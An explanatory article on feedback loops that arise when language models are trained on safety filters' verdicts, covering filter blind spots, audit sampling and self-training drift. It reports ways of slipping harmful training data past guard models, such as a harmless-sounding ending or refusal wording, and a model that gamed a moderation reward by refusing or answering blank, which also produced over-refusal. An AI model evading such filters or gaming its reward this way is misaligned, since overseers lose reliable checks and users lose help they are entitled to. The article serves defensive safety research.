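# Feedback loops from training AI models on their own safety filters' verdicts

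## How a safety filter's verdicts become training data

A safety filter, which papers also call a guard model, is a model that reads prompts to an AI system, or the system's outputs, and labels each one as acceptable or not. This label is the filter's verdict, either accept or reject, and is sometimes based on a score. Companies that run large language models (the programs behind chatbots) use these filters to keep harmful text from reaching users.

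Training a language model to behave safely takes many thousands of judgments about which outputs are acceptable. A filter can supply these faster than people can and at almost no cost, so many developers train the model on a filter's verdicts, sometimes those of the same filter that will later check it. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) describes it as a standard approach to train a model so that the filter rejects its outputs less often. This creates a feedback loop in which the model learns the filter's standards and can also learn its errors. If developers then retrain the filter on the results, the filter can lose whatever ability it had to catch those errors.

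### What the filter does and where it sits

Most current filters are language models that developers have retrained to classify. The developers collect prompts and answers, label them, and train the filter to reproduce the labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes using more than 1.19 million samples for the filter Qwen3Guard. Models with safety training rarely write anything harmful, so the team took unsafe answers from base models, which have had no such training. Where no person had labelled an item, several Qwen models voted on its label. On a small set with human labels, these votes reached an F1 above 0.9, where F1 combines the share of harmful items that a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Human labellers and the models assisting them both introduce errors (*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, 2026), and the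 filter learns some of these errors from the labels.

In the simplest arrangement, the filter checks each finished answer. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) formalizes this. The model writes an answer y to a prompt x, the filter assigns a label s, and the user receives y if s = 1 (safe) or a stock refusal if s = 0. This requires running a second model on every answer.

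A filter can also screen prompts before they reach the model. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compares two ways of using Jev, a commercial filter that returns a probability of harm. In one, the filter blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more. In the other, it blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and sent those below 0.3 straight to the model. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer, and the system released it only if the answer itself scored below 0.5.

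Filters err in two directions. A false accept is a harmful output that the filter accepts, and a false reject is a harmless output that it rejects. The detection rate is the share of harmful outputs that it rejects; papers call this the true positive rate or recall. Suppose that a model writes 100,000 outputs, of which 2,000 are harmful, and that the filter rejects 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Then it accepts:

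- 2,000 × 0.10 = 200 harmful outputs
- 98,000 × 0.99 = 97,020 harmless outputs

The filter accepts 97,220 outputs, of which 0.21% are harmful, down from 2% before filtering. It rejects 1,800 harmful outputs and 980 harmless ones, so slightly more than a third of its rejections are mistakes.

### How a verdict enters training

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then train it further to shape its behaviour, and they can use a safety filter's verdicts in each of the usual methods.

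Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example answers and adjusts it until such answers become more probable. Here the verdict decides which examples stay in the set. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, had a model answer harmful prompts under an added instruction to refuse, and benign prompts without it. They passed all the answers to Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 and fine-tuned the model on the accepted ones. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes answer y to prompt x, the target of this training is

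π⁺(y|x) = π(y|x) · φ(x,y) / α(x)

where φ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and α(x) is the probability that the filter accepts an answer to x. Harm appears nowhere in the formula. Accepted answers keep their proportions relative to one another, whether or not the filter was right to accept them, so the 200 harmful outputs in the example count as much, one for one, as the 97,020 harmless ones.

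Large developers work this way too. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA gathered unsafe prompts from four datasets, added instructions that steer the model towards a suitable refusal, and filtered the responses with a content-safety classifier. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes a variant that revises the answers a filter flags and keeps the revisions, which gave safer models than dropping the answers. Unsafe answers that the filter wrongly accepts still enter the training set unrevised.

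Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the model on these pairs without a separate scoring model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) builds such pairs for an agent that operates web pages. A checker marks each of the agent's steps PASS or FAIL. When two attempts reach the same page state and then diverge, the paper pairs the passing action with the failing one. This checker judges whether the agent is doing its task (one failure was setting a priority field to Low when the goal specified High), but a harm filter's verdicts could be used to build pairs in the same way.

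Preference training can use scores instead of plain accept-or-reject verdicts. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese language model whose developers sampled four answers to each prompt in a set that included safety-related instructions. A judge model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. In preference training, a harmful output that the filter accepts by mistake can become a chosen answer, and a harmless one that it rejects by mistake can become a rejected answer. Filtered fine-tuning only loses the 980 harmless outputs that the filter rejected by mistake, while preference training can teach the model to avoid them.

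Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers. The model writes an answer, the filter supplies a reward for it, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. The reward can be 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, or it can be based on the score behind the verdict. Developers often add a KL penalty, a term that penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model's output probabilities.

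Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, took their safety reward from a moderation service, OpenAI's Moderation API. The service returns a harm score between 0 and 1 for each of several topics, such as harassment and violence. If s is the highest of these scores, an answer to a harmful prompt earns

r = 1 if s < 0.1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

The 0.1 threshold leaves the model some room to explore, but many harmless answers are unhelpful. A model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail can earn this reward by refusing flatly, remarking that cocktails are sweet, or giving a blank reply. In early runs that used only harmful prompts, the reward soon stopped rising, the answers got shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too, a fault known as over-refusal. Kim and colleagues responded by adding harmless prompts and rewarding the answers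 to those prompts with a separate model that scores helpfulness.

Current pipelines use the same signal. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety judge that scores responses to both harmful and harmless tasks, with safety tasks fixed at 5% of the training mixture. During this stage, the model tended to get better at refusing harmful requests and worse at complying with harmless ones, but a later training stage reversed the trend. The Qwen Team has also used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as a reward. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) set the reward to one minus Jev's probability of harm. Their judge calls cost between $1.60 and $2.20 for a run of 76,800 outputs, which explains much of the method's appeal.

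### When the filter learns from itself

Developers can also retrain the filter itself on its own verdicts. This is a form of self-training, in which a model is trained on labels that it, or an earlier version of it, produced. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, did this with an image filter. After each round of training, the filter and three other models voted on whether each image belonged to its labelled category, and only images with a high enough weighted score stayed in the training set. The filter's vote had weight w·√epoch, where epoch is the round number, and the other three models shared the remaining weight equally. If w were 0.2, for instance, the filter would have less weight than each of the other models in the first round (0.2 against 0.27) but twice as much by the fourth (0.4 against 0.2). Xu and colleagues justify the increase by the filter's rising accuracy, but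 it also means that the other models' votes count for less each round, including on images the filter gets wrong.

The Qwen Team split its training data in two, trained filters on each half and used them to relabel the other half, so that no filter relabelled the data it was trained on. An error present in both halves can still remain after relabelling.

The feedback loop behaves differently depending on whether the filter is retrained along with the model. In each round, the model generates outputs, the filter judges them, and the developers train the model on the result. If the filter stays fixed, its verdict on any given text never changes, and only the mix of texts the model produces changes between rounds. If the filter is retrained too, its next version learns from outputs that the previous version accepted, written by a model already trained on earlier verdicts. The filter's errors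 can then change, so the previous round's measurement of them may no longer hold.

People have worried about such loops for about as long as they have used them in language models. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) used one model to provoke another into bad answers and a classifier to detect those answers. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al.) had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers for use in fine-tuning, and had a model choose the better of two answers for use in reinforcement learning. A forum post from January 2023 warned that if the original model has alignment failures, meaning that it does something other than what its developers intended, fine-tuning it on its own outputs could amplify them. The post included no experiments and acknowledged that published ones had so far found more benefit than harm. It recommended keeping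 people at the centre of the feedback, even though that is slower.

### Random errors and blind spots

Whether a loop amplifies a filter's errors depends heavily on how those errors are spread. The 200 harmful outputs that the filter accepted could be random errors, meaning that the filter has the same 10% chance of missing any harmful output. They could also come from a blind spot, a kind of harmful output that the filter systematically accepts. For example, 250 of the 2,000 harmful outputs might be dangerous medical advice in a reassuring tone, and all 200 false accepts might come from that group.

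| | Random errors | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs accepted | 200 | 200 |
| Overall detection rate | 90% | 90% |
| Detection rate for the one kind | 90% | 20% |
| Detection rate for all other kinds | 90% | 100% |
| The kind's share of harmful outputs before filtering | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| The kind's share of harmful outputs after filtering | 12.5% | 100% |

The first two rows are identical, so the overall detection rates don't distinguish the two filters, but the training data they produce is very different. With random errors, the accepted set holds about 25 examples of the medical advice, or 0.03% of the set. With the blind spot, it holds 200, or 0.21%, only slightly below the 0.25% share before filtering, and all the harmful examples that remain are of this kind. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for acceptance, harmful advice of this kind would earn the reward four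 times in five, while any other harmful output never would.

Real filters have blind spots, some of them large. On one multilingual set of prompts, the Qwen Team measured the filter WildGuard's F1 score at 93.9 out of 100 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. Training data can also create blind spots. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that the dataset behind WildGuard contains 10,651 refusals among its responses to harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". A filter trained on such data can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as proof of safety and then accept a harmful answer that contains it, a problem that more data of the same kind would not fix.

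Different filters can also share a blind spot. In a test by Lee, Moon and colleagues, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, compared with about 3 if the two filters' errors were independent. When the researchers used Jev's probabilities as a reward, the result resembled the blind-spot column of the table. In their main run, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful prompts. Across eleven runs, though, such answers made up a larger share of the remaining harmful answers in 37 of 44 comparisons. These figures rely on other models to decide what counts as harmful. When two people checked a sample of answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, the final human labels marked only 13.3% as harmful, so the blind spot is probably much smaller than the automatic counts suggest.

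## Measuring what the filter misses before using its verdicts

Developers compare filters on public benchmarks, which are sets of labelled examples. These mostly provide overall figures, which can't distinguish random errors from a blind spot. To learn where false accepts occur, people have to read a random sample of the outputs that the filter accepted. This human audit should happen before developers train on any of the filter's verdicts.

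### What a benchmark score leaves out

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the least useful figure. The example filter gets 98.8% of its 100,000 verdicts right, but a filter that accepted everything would get 98% right. F1 is better, though it depends on what share of the test set is harmful. The example filter's error rates give an F1 of 0.94 on a benchmark that is half harmful, but only 0.75 on the model's own outputs, of which 2% are harmful.

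The choice of test items matters even more. The filter with a blind spot for reassuring medical advice would catch every harmful item on a benchmark that contained no such advice. Some benchmarks are also too easy to show differences between filters. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, five of seven rival filters scored an F1 of 98 or more out of 100 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful prompts. The same five scored between 51 and 76 on ToxicChat, which comes from conversations between users and a chatbot.

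### Errors that leave no trace

A false reject has a fair chance of being noticed, because a user who gets a needless refusal may complain. A false accept passes to the user or into the training set, and usually nobody looks at it again. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named it in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant.

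Lenders have the same difficulty. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls helping a company test whether software could improve its small-loan decisions. Where the software was stricter than the loan officers, the company could use repayment records to see who was right. Where the software would have granted a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misstates the models' accuracy for all applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining on accepted cases alone can end arbitrarily far from the model that full labels would give.

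With a safety filter, the unchecked cases are the ones it accepts. The closest parallel is medical screening, where doctors mostly biopsy patients with a positive result. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an example with 500 patients. Imaging shows something abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal images have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, imaging detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if disease is as common among all 400 patients with normal images as among the 40 who had a biopsy, imaging missed about 50 cases. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 detected cases, so the detection rate is 67/117, or 57%.

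Large platforms measure what their filters miss separately from what they catch. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found over 97% before anyone flagged it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. It added that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The company treats prevalence, which measures the violating content that people still see, as its most important metric.

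### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from the model that is about to be trained, answering the prompts that training will use, because a filter may make different errors on another model's text. Developers run the filter on these outputs, record every verdict, and draw at random from the accepted ones. If a share p of the accepted outputs is harmful, a sample of n contains no harmful output with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that probability has to fall to 0.05, which gives

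n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

In the running example p is 0.21%, so the audit needs about 1,450 labels, and these will turn up three harmful outputs on average.

By the same formula, if n random labels turn up nothing, the true share is probably below 3/n. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) applied this in *Beyond Simulations* to Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of them work. Clinicians read 600 random conversations and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six, but with no failures in 600 conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/600, or 0.5%. A judge model had also flagged all six, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 54% to 100%.

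Splitting the outputs into groups makes it possible to find a blind spot with far fewer labels. Suppose the model wrote 1,000 outputs of reassuring medical advice, including the 250 harmful ones. The filter with the blind spot accepts 200 of the harmful outputs and about 742 of the 750 harmless ones. Harmful outputs then make up 21% of what it accepts from this group, so labeling 13 of the accepted outputs is enough for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

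However, 13 clean labels would not clear a group, since up to 21% of its accepted outputs could still be harmful. A hundred clean labels lower that limit to about 3%, and 300 to 1%.

Nobody knows the weak groups in advance, so the audit should split outputs by topic, language and format, including length, code and the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. One sample can serve for all of these splits. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest draws a single sample each day and breaks it down by country, part of the site and age of the content. Groups that are too small in the audit's sample need extra labels.

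Another model can suggest where to look for the filter's errors. *Clio* (2024) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that groups conversations into clusters and compares how often the safety classifiers flag each cluster with a separate score for how concerning it is. Clusters with high concern and few flags may contain false accepts. Clusters with low concern and many flags pointed to false rejects, such as requests for help with a résumé and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

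Pinterest also gives risky-looking content a higher chance of selection, then corrects for this by counting an item that had a 1 in 10 chance as ten items. A minimum selection weight gives every item some chance. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased, but a filter audit shouldn't take its risk scores from the filter under test. That filter gives low scores to outputs in its blind spots, so the sample would include fewer of the outputs the audit needs to find.

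### From labels to a detection rate

Finding a harmful output among the accepted ones shows that the filter misses something. Estimating how much it misses also requires labels on the rejected outputs. If a group has A accepted and R rejected outputs, and people find a share a of the accepted sample and a share r of the rejected sample harmful, then

detection rate = R·r / (R·r + A·a)

Cronin and Vickers applied this correction to the biopsies. In the medical-advice group, the filter rejected about 57 outputs, few enough to label them all, and 50 of them are harmful. A sample of 100 from the 942 accepted outputs would contain about 21 harmful ones. The resulting estimate of the share of harmful outputs the filter catches would usually fall between 16% and 28%, close enough to the true 20% to show that the filter is failing in this group.

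The overall rate is much harder to estimate. In the sample of 1,450, each harmful output represents 67 others. The estimated detection rate is 96% if the reviewers find one harmful output and 82% if they find six. Cronin and Vickers saw the same instability in their example, where going from two missed cases to one raised the corrected rate from 77% to 87%. Estimating the filter's overall rate to within about four percentage points would take about 12,000 labels.

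A customary sample size can't replace this calculation. Lawyers who search large document collections use "elusion" to mean the share of unread documents that are relevant. A sample of 2,399 documents measures elusion to within two percentage points, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes an "odd fixation" on that sample size in the field. That margin is too wide when the share being measured is 0.21%.

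Reviewers make mistakes too, and false alarms do the most damage when harm is rare. If reviewers wrongly marked 1% of harmless outputs as harmful, reading everything the example filter accepted would produce 970 false finds alongside 200 real ones. Dobi and colleagues correct for this with

true share = (measured share − f) / (s − f)

where s is the share of harmful items that the reviewers catch and f is their rate of false alarms. A second, more expert reviewer should also read every find, which costs little because there are so few. Reviewers should not see the filter's verdict while they label.

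Pinterest puts the saving from using a model as the reviewer at more than tenfold, but a model can fail badly in languages it handles poorly. In a pilot for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a prompt filter, a model checked whether 30 Amharic translations had kept the harmful intent of the English originals. It rejected 29 that manual review found accurate. A model reviewer may also share the filter's blind spots, so people need to label at least a random sample of each group.

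### How far filters disagree, and about what

The Qwen Team ran its own filter and competing filters on the same labelled responses. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for six of these filters, including Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. The average covers seven English test sets, including SafeRLHF and XSTest.

| Filter | SafeRLHF | XSTest | English average | Chinese political responses |
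|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 52.6 | 83.0 | 65.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45.2 | 89.8 | 70.7 | 28.0 |
| PolyGuard | 63.3 | 63.4 | 74.0 | 46.5 |
| NemoGuard | 57.6 | 86.2 | 78.1 | 26.3 |
| WildGuard | 64.2 | 94.7 | 79.9 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 70.5 | 93.7 | 83.9 | 90.4 |

Qwen3Guard has two settings, and its figures use whichever did better on each test set, which gives it an advantage. Even among the other filters, the ranking depends heavily on the test. WildGuard and PolyGuard score within a point of each other on SafeRLHF and 31 points apart on XSTest.

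The last column probably reflects the filters' policies more than their skill. Qwen's safety policy prohibits deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events and public figures, and the Qwen team built this test set itself. A filter that wasn't designed to catch such text will score badly even if it applies its own rules correctly.

Precision, the share of rejections that are correct, and recall, the detection rate, help show this. The Qwen Team compared both measures across filters and found that WildGuard agreed well with the labels of a prompt set called Aegis but rejected far too much of OpenAI's moderation set. Qwen3Guard's two settings provide a cleaner test because the filter's judgment is the same in both. The filter has a third label, "controversial", which a developer can treat as either harmful or acceptable. Treating it as harmful gives an F1 of 91.4 on Aegis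 and 68.8 on the OpenAI set; treating it as acceptable gives 76.0 and 81.3. The team found that this kind of inconsistency was milder for responses than for prompts.

Some of a filter's apparent errors are faults in the benchmark's labels. HaloGuard's developers reviewed its remaining failures and concluded that most of the harmful prompts it seemed to miss were mislabelled. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its own filter's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. Developers have an interest in reaching this conclusion about their own filters, but the labelling problem is real. *CourtGuard* (2026) relabelled samples from several benchmarks under a single policy and cautions that a changed label often reflects a different definition of harm, so the original label may not be wrong.

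Human reviewers differ for similar reasons. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a safe answer as unsafe because the user had asked for something harmful. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy didn't settle. Raters also differed in their values. College-educated raters tended to mark a suggestion of tea for a cough as unsafe, while raters with less education didn't.

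An audit therefore needs a written policy, and reviewers should record which rule each harmful output breaks. They should count clear violations as false accepts and keep a separate count of cases the policy doesn't settle until someone with authority over the policy decides them. Giving the filter the policy may not help. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that Llama Guard often missed insults and graphic media in posts from the social network Bluesky, even though the platform's policy explicitly defines both. Llama 4, a general model from the same family, followed the policy on insults.

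### Where blind spots come from

Many blind spots come from gaps in the training data. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up nearly half of its training data and Arabic less than 5%. WildGuard is weak in Arabic on responses as well as prompts, with an F1 on responses of 44.4, compared with 74.5 in English. An uneven mix of languages can also cause false rejects. The HaloGuard developers describe a failure in which the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was judged harmful with near certainty.

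The balance of labels also matters. When the Qwen Team doubled the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set, the filter began to accept borderline items it had previously rejected.

Labels can also correlate with the form of a response instead of its content, as they do for refusals in WildGuard's training data. Refusals make up half of the dataset's 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Feng and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in GR-Train, the training set of another family of filters, where only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled harmful. This pattern arises easily when developers take harmless examples from safety-trained models, which often refuse, and harmful examples from models without safety training.

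Real users also write in ways that no dataset anticipated. In 20,000 conversations with Ash, a judge model flagged 800 for possible suicide or self-harm risk. The safety classifier had also flagged 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80 of them. One user referred to self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours, and later messages in that code did not trigger the classifier.

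### What to know before training starts

For each group, developers should know how many outputs the filter accepted and rejected, what share of each set human reviewers judged harmful, and how uncertain those shares are. They should also know how often reviewers agreed and how many cases the policy didn't settle. If a group has too few labels, its detection rate is unknown, and developers shouldn't use the overall average instead. These figures apply only to the model version, filter version and threshold that were tested, so developers need new labels if any of the three changes.

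Setting the lowest acceptable detection rate before seeing the results also helps. In the example, the medical-advice group would fail any reasonable minimum, but it has only 942 of the 97,220 accepted outputs. People could label all of them, which would take fewer labels than the 1,450 an unsplit sample needs to find a single harmful output.

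## What the model copies from the filter in one round of training

Training on a filter's verdicts is a version of an older method in which one model learns from another model's labels. Experiments with image classifiers show how errors spread in such training, and a theory describes when they shrink instead. Language models add further problems because they learn the whole text of each accepted answer and can pick up habits from it that no filter would notice.

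### Learning from another model's labels

Self-training starts with a small set of items that people have labelled and a much larger set that nobody has. Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Self-Training Methods*, describe the usual steps:

1. Developers train a first model, the teacher, on the human labels.
2. The teacher labels the remaining items. Researchers call these pseudo-labels, since they are only predictions.
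3. A second model, the student, trains on both sets.
4. The student becomes the next teacher, and the process repeats.

A pseudo-label can be hard, meaning the single most likely class, or soft, meaning a probability for every class. A filter's verdict is a hard pseudo-label, and the score it is based on is a soft one.

Developers who retrain a filter on its own verdicts follow these same steps. When they fine-tune a language model on outputs the filter accepted, each output serves as a pseudo-label because it is used as the correct answer to its prompt.

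Suppose a model answers a certain prompt with openly harmful text 50% of the time, with harmful medical advice in a reassuring tone 30% of the time, and safely 20% of the time. The filter rejects the openly harmful answers and accepts the rest. If training reaches its target, each accepted answer becomes twice as probable, so the model gives the harmful medical advice 60% of the time and a safe answer 40% of the time. The share of answers that the filter rejects has fallen from 50% to zero, but the share that is harmful has fallen only from 80% to 60%, because the harmful medical advice has doubled.

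### Confirmation bias

A student fits the wrong pseudo-labels along with the right ones, becomes more confident in those errors, and repeats them when it labels the data for the next pass through it. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In their hardest test, they kept the labels on only 500 training images. The network trained on those 500 first. After that, its predicted probabilities at the end of each pass became the labels of all the other images for the next pass.

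Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixup, blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". This keeps the network from becoming too certain. The second was a minimum number of true labels in each batch, the group of images the network processes before each adjustment. With 500 true labels and batches of 100, an average batch contained about one, so the pseudo-labels on the other 99 largely determined what the network learned. They repeated the images with true labels until every batch had at least 16 of them.

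| Training method | Error with 500 true labels | Error with 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels, no remedy | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Training on only the 500 labelled images, with some extra distortion, gave an error of about 44%, so without a remedy the pseudo-labels probably raised the error. With 4,000 true labels, the first teacher was much better and the remedies mattered less. Repeating the true labels too often also raised the error. At 64 true labels per batch, the error with both remedies went back up to 19.4%.

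In safety training, the true labels come from the human audit. The 1,450 audit labels in the running example cover about 1.5% of the accepted outputs, close to the 1% share that failed here. Developers would have to repeat each label about a dozen times to reach 16%, though the best share for a language model could be quite different.

The timing of the true labels matters too. *Training from a Better Start Point* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2022) tracks the accuracy of pseudo-labels over 200 training steps on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points. After the first 25 steps, training corrected wrong pseudo-labels only slightly. The researchers then supplied better labels for a short stretch, either at the start of training or when it was a quarter, half or three quarters complete. Averaged over 20 runs, better labels helped more when they arrived earlier. A toy dataset can't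 establish how a large language model behaves, but the result suggests that it is better to correct a filter's known errors before training than to patch the model afterwards.

### When a student corrects its teacher

People use self-training because a student can become more accurate than its teacher. In experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, students trained on soft labels beat their teachers on two of three image sets. Accuracy rose from 75.7% to 81.2% on photographed digits and from 83.7% to 86.9% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and had the weakest teacher, accuracy fell from 63.9% to 62.2% with soft labels and to 59.2% with hard labels.

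Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved conditions under which the student improves. Their theorem is about classifiers, so it bears on retraining a filter more directly than on training the model that writes the text. It requires a consistency penalty, which charges the student for giving different labels to an item and to slightly altered copies of it. Two items count as neighbours if their altered copies overlap. The main assumption, expansion, concerns any small set V of items from one class:

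P(V and its neighbours) ≥ c · P(V)

Here P is a set's share of the class, and c has to be greater than 3. If V is a set of mislabelled items, it then has at least c − 1 times as many correctly labelled items around it. The consistency penalty makes neighbours take the same label, so the correct labels outvote the wrong ones. The result is

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

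where μ bounds the share of items whose true label a slight alteration can change. If c is 6 and μ is near zero, the student makes at most 40% as many errors as its teacher, without a single new human label.

Whether this works for a safety filter depends on where its errors are. Suppose the 250 harmful outputs of reassuring medical advice from the running example are similar to one another and to little else. The filter with random errors rejected 225 of them and missed 25. A new filter that has to treat all 250 alike fits these labels best by rejecting them all, so the 25 errors disappear. If the labels come instead from the filter with the blind spot, which rejected 50 and missed 200, the new filter fits them best by accepting all 250, and the detection rate for this kind of harm falls from 20% to zero.

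In terms of the theorem, the 200 missed outputs and their neighbours come to only 250 items, so c is 1.25 and the guarantee is gone. (The main theorem requires expansion of every small set. A variant requires it only of sets of mislabelled items, and it is this variant that distinguishes the two filters.)

The other assumption, a small μ, may also fail. If harmful and harmless advice read almost alike, training on the 742 or so harmless outputs that the filter accepted also makes the model more likely to accept the harmful ones, even when the filter's original errors were random. Wei and colleagues supported the expansion assumption with generated images, where they could search for neighbours directly. Neighbours are harder to define for text. Paraphrases are the obvious candidate, but changing one dose in a paragraph of medical advice can make it dangerous.

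### How much human labels limit the drift

Human labels can stop a filter's errors from growing indefinitely. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a system in which each round adds m items that people labelled and k items that the current model labelled. They track some measurable bias, which for a filter could be the share of medical advice that it labels acceptable. If each newly trained model departs from the bias of its training data by at most δ, the departure from the original human-labelled data never exceeds

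(m + k)/m · δ

The same limit follows from assuming that the bias settles at an excess of b. The model-labelled share of new data, k/(m + k), has that excess and the human-labelled share has none, so the average excess in the data is b · k/(m + k). The next model adds at most δ. Solving b = b · k/(m + k) + δ for b gives the formula.

The bias can reach 2δ if people label half of the new items, and 5δ if they label a fifth. If the filter supplies every label, m, the share that people label, is zero and the bias has no bound. People's labels also have to come from a random sample of the same inputs, so a team that reviews only what the filter rejected can't count those reviews towards m.

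When δ was small, Taori and Hashimoto saw little drift. In an image set where half the images were dogs, 90 rounds with 80% model labels raised the share of "dog" predictions by 0.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy also rose, by 1.6 points, because the dataset was growing, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the drift. In a second test, δ was large. People had labelled the subjects of certain images female 70% of the time, but the first model did so 90% of the time. Within 16 rounds the figure was 97%. Having people label half of the new items slowed the drift but did not make up for the first model's large error, and the figure still reached 95%.

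Much of δ can come from turning probabilities into verdicts. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of images that could show either a nurse or a doctor, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A classifier that always picks the more likely label labels all of these images as nurses, whereas one that picks labels at random in proportion to their probabilities keeps the ratio at two to one.

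A filter with a 50% threshold gives each output the more likely label. If a quarter of the 1,000 medical advice outputs were harmful and the filter couldn't tell which, its best score for each would be a 25% chance of harm. It would then accept all 1,000, and the labels would record no harm. A new filter trained on the scores (soft labels) instead of the accept-or-reject verdicts (hard labels) would learn the 25% rate. This may be part of why soft labels beat hard ones on all three of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' image datasets.

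The bound assumes that the inputs stay the same from round to round. That is reasonable for people tagging photographs, but training changes what a language model writes, and the filter's δ may be larger on the new text. The bound also failed in one of Taori and Hashimoto's own tests. When GPT-2 generated text by searching for the most probable continuation, the number of quotation marks per text rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds, more than the bound allowed. When it sampled its words instead, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

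### Accepted answers are learned whole

The filter judges each answer as a whole, and fine-tuning on an accepted answer makes every word of it more probable. If the filter accepts an answer that contains one dangerous paragraph, the model trains on that paragraph as fully as on the rest.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) tests how much this reduces a model's safety. The researchers started with a dataset consisting entirely of harmful examples, removed everything that a filter rejected, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model from Meta, on what was left. The safety score is the share of answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that GPT-4o judged safe. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 90.2%.

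| Filter | Harmful examples that it missed | Safety score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 3.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 3% | 79.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 18% | 56.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, with a harmless-sounding ending added to each example | 34% | 14.8% |

The last row shows the effect of mixed text. The harmful part of each example was unchanged, but the added ending caused the filter to misjudge the whole example, and the model then learned all of it, including the harmful part.

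This test is harsher than most filtered training. Every example was harmful, so everything that passed the filter was too, compared with 0.21% of the accepted outputs in the running example. A malicious user could upload an entirely harmful dataset to a fine-tuning service, but a model with safety training wouldn't write one. When the researchers mixed school mathematics problems, harmful examples and trusted safe examples in a 9:1:1 ratio, the same filtering gave a safety score of 94.2%. The table is better evidence that missed examples do damage than of how much damage they would do in ordinary use.

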